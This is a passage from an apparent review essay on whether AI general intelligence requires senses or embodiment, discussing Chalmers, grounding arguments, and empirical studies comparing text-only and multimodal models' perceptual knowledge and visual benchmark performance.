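4. So pure thinkers are possible, and thought does not require senses.

The objection to pure thinkers, beings that think without senses, that most worries Chalmers is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid with a different composition would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Scientists might similarly discover that all human thinking involves some state that depends on the senses. A machine without that state would only seem to think, and Chalmers calls what it does "schminking". He considers five theories that could supply such an essence. Each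 has a strong version about all thought, which would rule out pure thinkers, and a weak version about some thought, which would not.

| Theory | Strong version | Why Chalmers rejects the strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Every concept is partly sensory | This is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and even if all human concepts were sensory, a machine's might not be |
| Externalism | All thought partly consists of relations to one's surroundings | Thoughts about water may depend on there being water nearby, but the thought that two plus two is four need not |
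| Extended mind | All thinking partly consists of using tools outside the head | The usual argument for the theory compares outside processes with inside ones, so it assumes that some thinking happens inside |
| Embodied mind | All thinking partly consists of bodily processes | Recent reviews of the research favour the weak version |
| Enactive mind | All thinking partly consists of motor action | Arithmetic may need mental action, but probably not the ability to move a body |

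Chalmers's argument is weakest where it moves from finding no defeater, meaning no reason why a pure thinker would be impossible, to concluding that one is possible. In 1700 anyone could imagine water without hydrogen, and nobody could have named a defeater because nobody had identified hydrogen, but water without hydrogen was still impossible. Failing to find a defeater is good evidence only if one understands the subject well, and nobody yet understands thinking as well as chemists understand water. Chalmers admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive" and that a hidden essence may still turn up. The arguments do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that all thought needs senses.

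A follower of Harnad could also deny that we have really conceived of a pure thinker. When we imagine a machine judging that one plus one is two, we may be supplying the meaning of "one" and "two" ourselves, as we do when we read a calculator's display. This objection is less convincing for numbers than for a concept like "horse", because much of the meaning of "two" is its place among the other numbers, and a system could represent that without any contact with the outside world.

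Hidden essences also matter less to whether a machine is an AGI than to whether it thinks. If a machine that schminks can prove the same theorems and give the same advice as one that thinks, it will do equally well on any test of general intelligence. Chalmers would regard schminking and thinking as equals.

Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it shows only that senses are not part of what thinking is. They could still be needed to develop the ability to think. The man in Avicenna's thought experiment starts out fully formed, and Chalmers does not explain how a pure thinker would come to know any arithmetic. He thinks a human born with no working senses would very probably never become able to think. An AI system might likewise need senses during training.

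### What a thinker without senses could understand

A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic and itself. Chalmers believes it could also form theories about the outside world, for example that something causes its thoughts, or that three unknown quantities obey a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it could treat them as data and develop a small science to explain them. But it would understand only how things outside its mind relate to one another, not what red looks like or how pain feels.

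A language model is less isolated than a pure thinker, because it exchanges text with people. Chalmers therefore also considers a "thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can understand and produce language. It receives words in digital form, without hearing them or seeing them on a page.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Its own existence and thoughts | Yes | Yes |
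| Scientific laws | As speculation | Can also learn them from what people say |
| Barack Obama, water | Only as "whatever fits this description" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| Space | Mathematically, but arguably not as people experience it | The same |
| Red, loud, painful | Partly at best | Partly, but can use the words knowledgeably |
| Walking, dancing | Arguably only in theory | Arguably only in theory |
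| "That person over there" | No | Only by following a speaker who can see the person |

Most people who can think about Obama have never met him. They have read or heard his name from others, whose use of it goes back through earlier speakers to Obama himself. Chalmers argues that a thinker/talker could refer to him in the same way. He also imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on a planet where the liquid called "water" has a different chemical composition. They process the same text, but each refers to the liquid on its own planet because the people around it have been talking about that liquid.

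Language can causally link listeners to things they have never sensed, as when people born blind learn from sighted people that strawberries are red. Harnad accepts this for words like "zebra", provided the listener has learned other words directly through the senses. Chalmers thinks a system that can only think and talk could get the meanings of nearly all its words from other speakers. They disagree about whether at least some words need a direct connection to the senses.

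He does not claim that language models are thinker/talkers. Some critics have other reasons for denying that the models think, such as a lack of consciousness or of any intention to communicate, and he leaves those arguments aside.

### Is partial understanding enough for general intelligence?

Being able to think about some things is not enough for general intelligence. A pure thinker with no outputs could not answer questions, so it would fail every test of AGI, even if it were brilliant at mathematics. The thinker/talker, which resembles the text-only theorem prover, is a better candidate. Whether it could be generally intelligent depends partly on how much its incomplete concepts would limit it.

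Philosophers often discuss such concepts with the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Chalmers doubts that this would let her answer any new questions if she were a perfect reasoner, though it might help her answer faster the questions she could already answer. An ordinary person would probably answer questions better after leaving the room. So an incomplete concept of red need not lower a system's performance if it has enough information and reasons well enough. These conditions are hard to meet, since no real system knows every physical fact about colour.

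In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a March 2023 debate, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He concludes that some kinds of understanding need sensory grounding but good enough performance on cognitive tasks does not. Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, so a system could meet them without knowing what red looks like.

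A definition of general intelligence also cannot reasonably require every sensory concept. People do not know what it is like to navigate by echoes as bats do, and people born blind are generally intelligent without a full concept of red. But a thinker/talker lacks all such concepts, and perhaps part of the concept of space. No argument about the nature of thought settles how many of these concepts a system can lack and still be generally intelligent.

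A text-only model would fail an ordinary vision test because it cannot receive a picture directly. But an image file is a string of numbers, which somebody could give to the model as text. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a text-only model that handled such files well would be doing something like sensing. How well real models do this, and whether training on images improves them, are empirical questions.

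### Grounding without a body

Even if intelligence needs some connection to the world, it may not need a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs a connection between symbols and an external reality, but not physical presence in the world. They compare five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and conclude that an agent with four properties would satisfy all of them:

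- **Motivation.** The agent has to prefer some states of its environment to others. Symbols on their own do not come ranked as good or bad, so the ranking requires grounding.
- **Prediction.** This does not require grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
- **Understanding of causality.** The agent has to act and see what changes, in an environment with consistent rules.
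- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs to know which results were better, which again takes grounding, and it needs a method of improving. Programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error without a body.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, because three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body. They imagine a language model that has to earn money on the internet. It writes software, sells it, compares what each product earns and drops the ones that do badly. A human helper transfers the money and gets past checks meant to keep out bots, but only on the model's instructions. Some tasks therefore require a person or a body in practice, but this does not show that the model needs a body to be intelligent.

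Ma and Narayanan's argument about bodies is stronger than their argument about grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body can have all four, then intelligence does not require a body. But to show that intelligence requires grounding, they would have to show that nothing could be intelligent without at least one of the three grounded properties. They show only that prediction alone would not satisfy the five definitions, so some property not on their list might still satisfy them.

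Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that much also depends on the definitions. Their four properties of intelligence do not include any particular breadth of ability. They accept that a feel for how physical objects behave may need a body, but reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, and a digital environment may contain no such objects. This reply does not work for AGI, which has to match people, who know a good deal about physical objects. Ma and Narayanan think a system could in principle learn this from images and sound, but concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expect intelligent machines to arise first through embodiment. They therefore reject the claim that having a body is part of being intelligent, but accept much of the case that a system needs one to become intelligent.

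They use "grounding" much more loosely than Harnad did. They count people's ratings of a model's answers and feedback from software tools, neither of which involves anything like sight or touch. They would presumably deny that a pure thinker is intelligent, because it cannot interact with anything, but a thinker/talker with an internet connection might qualify.

### Arguments that intelligence needs a body

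In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Their definition of embodiment includes simulated bodies, such as that of a robot learning to walk in a simulated world, whereas Ma and Narayanan's requires a presence in the physical world. The disagreement is therefore partly about the definition of embodiment, but the two papers also seem to disagree about whether the model that earns money online, which has neither a physical nor a simulated body, could have general intelligence.

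Fellous and colleagues argue that intelligence requires a body, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, have bodies. They add that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. But evolution works on organisms, and all organisms have bodies, so every intelligence that evolved would have a body whether or not intelligence needed one. The agreed examples are therefore very weak evidence that having a body is part of what intelligence is. They also all contain carbon and were once young, but that doesn't make either feature a requirement for intelligence.

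In a similar reply, Ma and Narayanan suggest that survival in the physical world happened to be a goal hard enough to produce intelligence, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment might do the same. Bakshi treats human intelligence as a sample of one, so researchers have to work out which of its features any general intelligence would need and which are incidental.

Fellous and colleagues also give a developmental reason: an agent that explores and changes its environment, and experiences the results, can learn how things work and which outcomes are good or bad for it. This argument is more persuasive, though the benefits might come from any kind of interaction. For example, a program can also learn from the results of its actions when it runs code it has written and the code crashes.

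Joe Paton, a neuroscientist and one of the workshop participants who added their own statements, asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. On Chalmers's account, it could understand the word in part, and a child born without hands can learn it by watching other people. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who also added a statement, would drop the term AGI and separate human-like AI, which he thinks needs some form of embodiment, from systems that automate economic work. He compares the latter to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which answers questions and acts through software.

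Tan and Jaiswal (2023) go further in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They argue that AGI cannot emerge without a physical or virtual body. They start from general-purpose robots, which they think are probably the most common reason for interest in AGI. A system that could not act in the world would be much less useful. Usefulness is a practical requirement, though, and a system can be intelligent without being useful for every purpose.

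They also argue that even abstract planning has to allow for physical constraints, such as the height of a ceiling or the weight a floor can bear. But a planner only needs to know about these constraints. The manager of a removal firm, for example, can plan a move from a floor plan without lifting anything. The argument supports a developmental requirement only if a system cannot learn enough about ceilings and floors from sources other than physical experience.

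Tan and Jaiswal think language is too poor a source of knowledge, because a sentence gives one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of it out. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that someone must have cooked it and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection. They also say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat must eventually rest on people having eaten similar ones. That is true, but whoever gives the explanation need not have eaten any. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous learned it without eating one.

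Their last argument is that there is no agreed test for AGI, so they believe most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced until a system had controlled a robot successfully in the real world for a long time. This is a prediction about researchers' opinions, and it does not support a constitutive, developmental or practical requirement. A system might be generally intelligent before anyone had convincing evidence of it. The argument also requires a physical robot, although a virtual environment is enough under the paper's own definition of embodiment.

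*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) treats embodiment as part of intelligence itself, one of four elements along with invention, inference and self-awareness. A body creates needs, which drive behaviour, and it provides facts against which an agent can check its beliefs. But the paper also says that a good notion of intelligence would ideally recognise agents with "no embodiment at all", which is hard to reconcile with the list. An agent might also get both benefits without a body, since people can give it goals and it can check its beliefs about a program by running the program.

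Bakshi, who works at a law firm, examines embodiment as one of 23 proposed constraints on general intelligence. Bakshi cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. They trace the idea of understanding to grasping things, and the idea of "more" to things piling up. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients who could still reason logically but made bad decisions because they had lost access to signals from their bodies. Bakshi concludes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence.

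Bakshi defends a more moderate claim, that embodied experience provides mental structures which training on language alone cannot. On this view, embodied experience is needed to develop those structures, but not for general intelligence as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own rule that its list should include only constraints every general intelligence would need. The claim may also go beyond the evidence, which concerns how people form ideas. Children may get the idea of "more" from watching things pile up, but a machine might still be able to get it from text.

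## What can a model learn about the world from text alone, and what do images add?

Children always learn to talk while seeing, hearing or touching things, but researchers can train a model on text alone and test whether it learns an idea such as "more". The results bear on whether general intelligence needs senses to develop. If a text-only model learned as much about the world as one also trained on images and sound, it would be hard to argue that a machine needs senses of its own.

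### Maps of colour and direction

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, and phrases it treats similarly get similar lists. Researchers can treat these lists as positions on a map and test whether colours that look alike to people are close together on it. If people find red more like orange than like blue, for example, red should be closer to orange on the model's map. The researchers measure the distance between every pair of colours on this map and on a map of human colour perception, then calculate how well the two sets of distances correlate.

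In 2021 Mostafa Abdou, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues did this with language models much smaller than today's. The two maps matched better than chance, and matched more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

A matching map does not show that a model could connect its words to anything outside the text. In 2022 Roma Patel and Pavlick tested this by giving models a few examples of a word in use, such as "left" paired with a small grid typed out in characters. They then asked about related words missing from the examples, such as "right". The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 got several of the new words right. It seemed to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to the grid.

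Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that if a text-only model and a grounded one represent a concept in measurably the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for that concept. If they differ, data from people can show which better models the human mind. Chalmers describes the colour and direction maps of the two kinds of model as nearly identical in structure, and expects models with such similar maps to perform similarly.

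Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for the maps at each layer, or stage of processing, of four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models short descriptions of colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions, and measured the distance between two lists of numbers, h₁ and h₂, as

d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

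The colours formed a ring much like the colour wheel, and the tones formed an arc from low to high. Taste matched the human map only roughly. The ring and the arc were faint in the early layers, clearest in the middle and weaker again towards the end. A researcher who examined only the last layer could therefore miss a colour map present in a model's earlier layers.

The method may overstate how much the models have learned about colour. Singh and Chopra identified each colour by a web code such as #9B081A, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue, and each tone by its frequency in hertz. A model could get part of the order from these numbers, without using anything people have written about how colours look or notes sound.

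### Similarity judgements

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of stimuli were and compared the answers with people's. For colours, GPT-4's answers correlated 0.84 with people's when it received web codes and 0.79 when it received ordinary colour names, so the numbers in the codes helped only a little. The correlation was still 0.53 when it received only words that people associate with each colour.

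GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, so the two older models are the better test of what a model can learn from text alone. Their answers about pitch, loudness and colour correlated with people's at above 0.6. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.89 for loudness, but only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note.

Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, although notes closer together in frequency sound less alike. In the pitch results, the models' judgements had the same peak at the octave. The models could not have copied the answers, because Marjieh and colleagues had collected the human data themselves and had not yet published it. The models might have used tables in their training data to convert each frequency to a note name, so the researchers shifted the frequencies slightly so that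 they matched no standard note. The correlations stayed between 0.86 and 0.95.

The models' answers also reflected differences between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a similar division when asked in Russian. They were less accurate at naming colours than at comparing them. Out of 330 colour samples, GPT-4 called 46 turquoise, while turquoise was the most common name people gave for only 15.

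### Ratings across the senses

Colour and pitch may be unusually easy to learn from text, because people have written about them in detail, with names, numbers and theories. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 4,442 ordinary words, using two existing collections of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, do not mention a sense or a body part. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they use a particular part of the body. A flower, for example, gets one rating for smell and another for the torso.

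GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. All four models matched people best on the general scales, which mention neither senses nor body parts. Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people and counted the cases in which the model seemed to agree with a person at least as well as another person did. This happened in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement cases.

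*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5's median correlation with people was 0.64 on the general scales and 0.35 on the sensory and movement scales. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.77 and 0.57. GPT-3.5's correlation was over 0.90 for pleasantness but only 0.38 for the use of feet and legs.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe the movements involved in everyday actions, so text contains little about them. For example, someone who writes that they climbed the stairs rarely mentions bending their knees. Another possibility is that people learn about movement mainly by moving. More writing about movement would help a model only if the first explanation is right.

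GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to sight. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.76 on the visual scale, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, and 0.91 on how easy a thing is to imagine, compared with 0.26. How closely a scale relates to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helped, but they acknowledge that the companies have not revealed enough about the models to isolate its effect.

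One result from the same study weakens the case for images. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only Chinese model from late 2024, did about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text can apparently produce a similar improvement.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) also found little sign that extra modalities help. They compared OpenAI models' ratings of 3,611 words with people's on the same six sensory scales. GPT-4o handles sound and video in addition to text and images, but overall its ratings were further from people's than GPT-4's were. The last column of the table shows how well two groups of ten people agreed with each other.

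| Sense | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text, images) | GPT-4o (text, images, sound, video) | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on smell, which photographs don't record. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on hearing, even though it was trained on sound. These results suggest that the models' general quality matters more than which senses their training data covers. However, OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a difference in size could hide a benefit from sound or video.

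A model's poor ratings also do not prove that it lacks the knowledge. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, one study found that further training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings. The training may have taught the model how people use the scale, or supplied information that ordinary text leaves out.

### What models mention without being asked

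In the rating studies, researchers tell the model which sense to think about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four groups: things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often.

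Chlapanis and colleagues then compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each of 293 words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. The people had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which might have lowered the models' correlations. But a second experiment with other words and categories gave nearly the same result, with correlations of 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

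The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named scales. The best model scored only about 0.1 below the agreement between people. Larger models gave better ratings but did not list more human-like associations. The researchers also found features in two of Google's Gemma 3 models that corresponded to categories such as "social", and strengthening a feature made the model mention more things in that category. The models therefore seem to have much of the information but to use it less readily than people do.

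This difference from people is not clearly a lack of intelligence. A model that associates "justice" more readily with courts than with anger may still reason well about justice. Images don't seem to remove the difference either. The three named models accept images, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodality did not close the gap.

### How text prepares a model to see

A model trained only on text can draw a picture by writing a program that produces it. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used such drawings to train a separate vision model, which then recognised things in real photographs.

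Han and colleagues studied which kinds of text help a model learn to see. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each one to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. They gave every model the same training on images and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Most of the experiments used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

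Descriptions of how things look improved the results, but adding more than a small amount made little further difference. Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the mixture. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. Han and colleagues then trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each. The model with more reasoning text and less fiction averaged 38.6% on the picture questions, compared with 37.3% for the other, and was also slightly better at language.

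They conclude that a model learns two separable things from text. One is an ability to reason about what is in a picture, which comes mainly from reasoning text and improved with all three vision encoders they tried. The other is a readiness to recognise things, which comes from varied text and depends much more on the encoder and on later training with images. In the example of the sofa and the doorway, text teaches a model much of what it needs to judge whether the sofa will fit, but the model still needs images to learn which object is the sofa.

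The evidence for two separate abilities is only moderate. Across 105 models, scores on the two groups of questions that mainly test recognition had a correlation of 0.37, and scores on the two that mainly test reasoning had a correlation of 0.33. The differences between mixtures were often a percentage point or less, and Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. Every model also trained on images before the tests, so the results show that text makes it easier to learn to see, but not that text can replace seeing.

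### Do images help with text?

The opposite question is whether learning from images makes a model better at tasks that involve only text. In 2023, OpenAI gave an early indication by publishing exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, the version with vision scored 163 and the version without it scored 157. On one school mathematics competition, the version without vision scored 36 out of 150 and the version with vision scored 30.

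Chalmers finds the benefit of images surprisingly small, given how much information a picture can hold, and suggests that the images may have contained facts missing from the text. The comparison could overstate the benefit for text tasks, because some exam questions included pictures that only one version could process. Chalmers predicts that a powerful text-only model would do equally well if given the same information in words. Nobody has tested this at full scale, because it would require writing descriptions of billions of images.

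Images seem to help models with concrete words. Trott describes a 2018 model that could draw on a large collection of text and Google's images to predict which words people would find similar. It did best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and mainly on text for abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sandro Pezzelle and others, which found that training on images brought models closer to people on pairs of concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones.

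Images might matter more to a learner that has read very little. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits models to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence. In 2024 it added a track for models that also learn from images, with half of the words in plain text and half in text paired with pictures. No entry in this track beat the organisers' own models, which also used images. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to combine images and text than of whether images help.

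In a more direct comparison for the 2023 competition, Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt varied the amounts of text and images separately and found that adding images neither harmed a model's language ability nor consistently improved it. They could do only a few training runs, so they might have missed a small benefit. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas reported in 2024 that images helped models learn the meanings of words, but almost only when the models had little text.

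### Sharing a fixed budget

Training on images also has a cost. A model has a limited number of parameters and its developer can afford a limited amount of computation, so time spent on images is time not spent on text. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2023 with over 250 training runs, using seven kinds of data and models from 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They describe a model that learns from two kinds of data with a formula of this form:

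L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the two kinds of data, and L₁ and L₂ are the errors of separate models that each learn from one kind. C is the most that learning from both kinds together can reduce the error. The last two terms are the error added by making both kinds share a model, and they shrink as the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D, increase.

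Suppose C, the reduction in error from sharing one model between modalities, is 0.10. If sharing also adds 0.15 to the error of a small model, that model's error is 0.05 higher than the average for two separate models. If sharing adds only 0.04 in a large model, the error is 0.06 lower. Extra modalities can therefore do harm in an experiment with small models when the same data would help a large one. Aghajanyan and colleagues checked the formula by training a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it outperformed the corresponding single-modality models. Because the formula concerns average error, a lower L could come from better predictions of speech with no improvement on text.

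In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Shengbang Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, images and video and compared them at equal amounts of computation. The visual and language data complemented each other, but vision needed far more data than language for the same computation. The most efficient balance between model size and data therefore differs for the two, and a design that suits one will work less well for the other. They reduced this problem with a model in which different groups of parameters specialise in different inputs.

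Some developers now report that training on visual tasks also improves a model's performance on text. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model by trial and error on visual tasks, and its scores on two text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by about 2 percentage points. But comparing scores before and after training cannot show whether the same amount of extra practice on text would have helped as much.

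So far, images have produced small and inconsistent gains on text tasks. Either they add little that text lacks, or current methods are poor at using what they add.

### LeCun's argument from a child's visual data

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that the second explanation is right, and that machines will not reach human-level intelligence by learning from text. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he supported this view by comparing the data that a child and a language model receive:

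- **The model.** A large language model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read at 12 hours a day.
- **The child.** A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes a second. Over 16,000 hours, this comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes.

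By this estimate, the child has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes alone as the model received from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from experience of the physical world.

The figure of 50 is uncertain. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. At that rate two eyes send about 2.5 million bytes a second, an eighth of the rate LeCun used, and the child would have received only about 7 times as much data as the model. Developers also train models on more text now. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which would reduce the ratio to about 2.

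A more serious objection is that much of what a child sees is redundant. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes by LeCun's estimate and learns almost nothing new. LeCun accepts that vision is highly redundant but regards this as an advantage, because a system can learn the structure of the world only from patterns that repeat. This is a fair reply, but if much of the data is redundant, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

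Blind children are also a problem for the argument. They receive no visual data, so they should be far behind sighted children if the quantity of visual data explained human intelligence, but blindness alone does not have that effect. LeCun answers that people can become intelligent without sight, and even without sight and hearing, but not without touch, which also carries a good deal of data. This changes the claim about vision into a claim that a learner needs at least one rich sense. The human evidence cannot refute that claim, because everyone in the studies had such a sense.

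A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that text models need. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. The child's senses may explain the difference, but so may the brain it inherits, or the chance to ask questions and try things out. In the BabyLM experiments, pictures did not make up for a shortage of words. This is weak evidence against the senses as the explanation, because photographs with captions are a poor substitute for several years of watching people handle the things they talk about.

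### Text written by people who can see

Almost everything a text-only model reads comes from people with senses. When someone writes that a ripe banana is yellow and smells sweet, they pass on what they or another person perceived. Marjieh and colleagues compare the model to an explorer who reaches an abandoned planet and tries to work out from its former inhabitants' writings how the world looked and sounded to them. The explorer might learn a great deal, but only because the inhabitants could see and hear.

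Chalmers calls this an indirect sort of sensory grounding. A model may also receive some of it after its initial training, when people draw on their own experience of the world to rate its answers. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far sensory experience can be separated from language. If language already contains much of what the senses provide, comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one is partly comparing two ways of receiving the same information. Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, suggests in *Language writ large* that some of the models' apparent understanding may come from constraints built into human language, which become visible only in very large amounts of it.

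A developmental requirement can therefore apply to the model or to the people it learns from. The experiments show that a model can learn a good deal about colour, pitch and space without perceiving anything itself, and rather less about smell, taste and movement. They cannot show that it could learn this if nobody had ever perceived anything. Testing that would require a large body of writing about the world by authors who had never sensed it, and no such writing exists.

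## How well do current models see and hear, and does this distort their reasoning scores?

The leading models of late 2026 answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, and most of their remaining mistakes on these questions come from misreading the picture. Misreading can also lower their reasoning scores, because many reasoning tests present problems as pictures, and a model that misreads the picture will usually get the problem wrong however well it reasons.

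### Easy questions asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

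The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models passed 85.8% of the families on average, although all five could solve every family at least once. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

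GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did this much more often, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families.

Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media. They sorted 500 trial questions into 23 skills, then wrote new questions that each targeted one skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to be surprising that a leading model would fail it.

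Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each original question in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. The best models scored higher on a single try, though their scores also cover the variants. The raters' average comes from single attempts, so it does not show how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

Kelly and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake and found that 73% were errors of visual perception. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the two main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, which accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, which accounted for 23%.

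Only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include pictures. If visual errors occur only on those questions, and the models attempted every question equally often, the models were at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong when it had a picture. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if they make the mistake before they start reasoning.

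### Harder visual tests

Other recent tests show much larger gaps between models and people, partly because their designers looked for questions that models fail. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images for *HumanSightBench*. Three people, working independently, all had to answer each question correctly. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the image, and then those that models had already mastered.

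GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. Scores varied widely by skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences, but no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, people score 100% by design and models score lower than they would on a random sample of everyday images. The test is therefore better evidence of which visual skills models lack than of how often they misread pictures in ordinary use.

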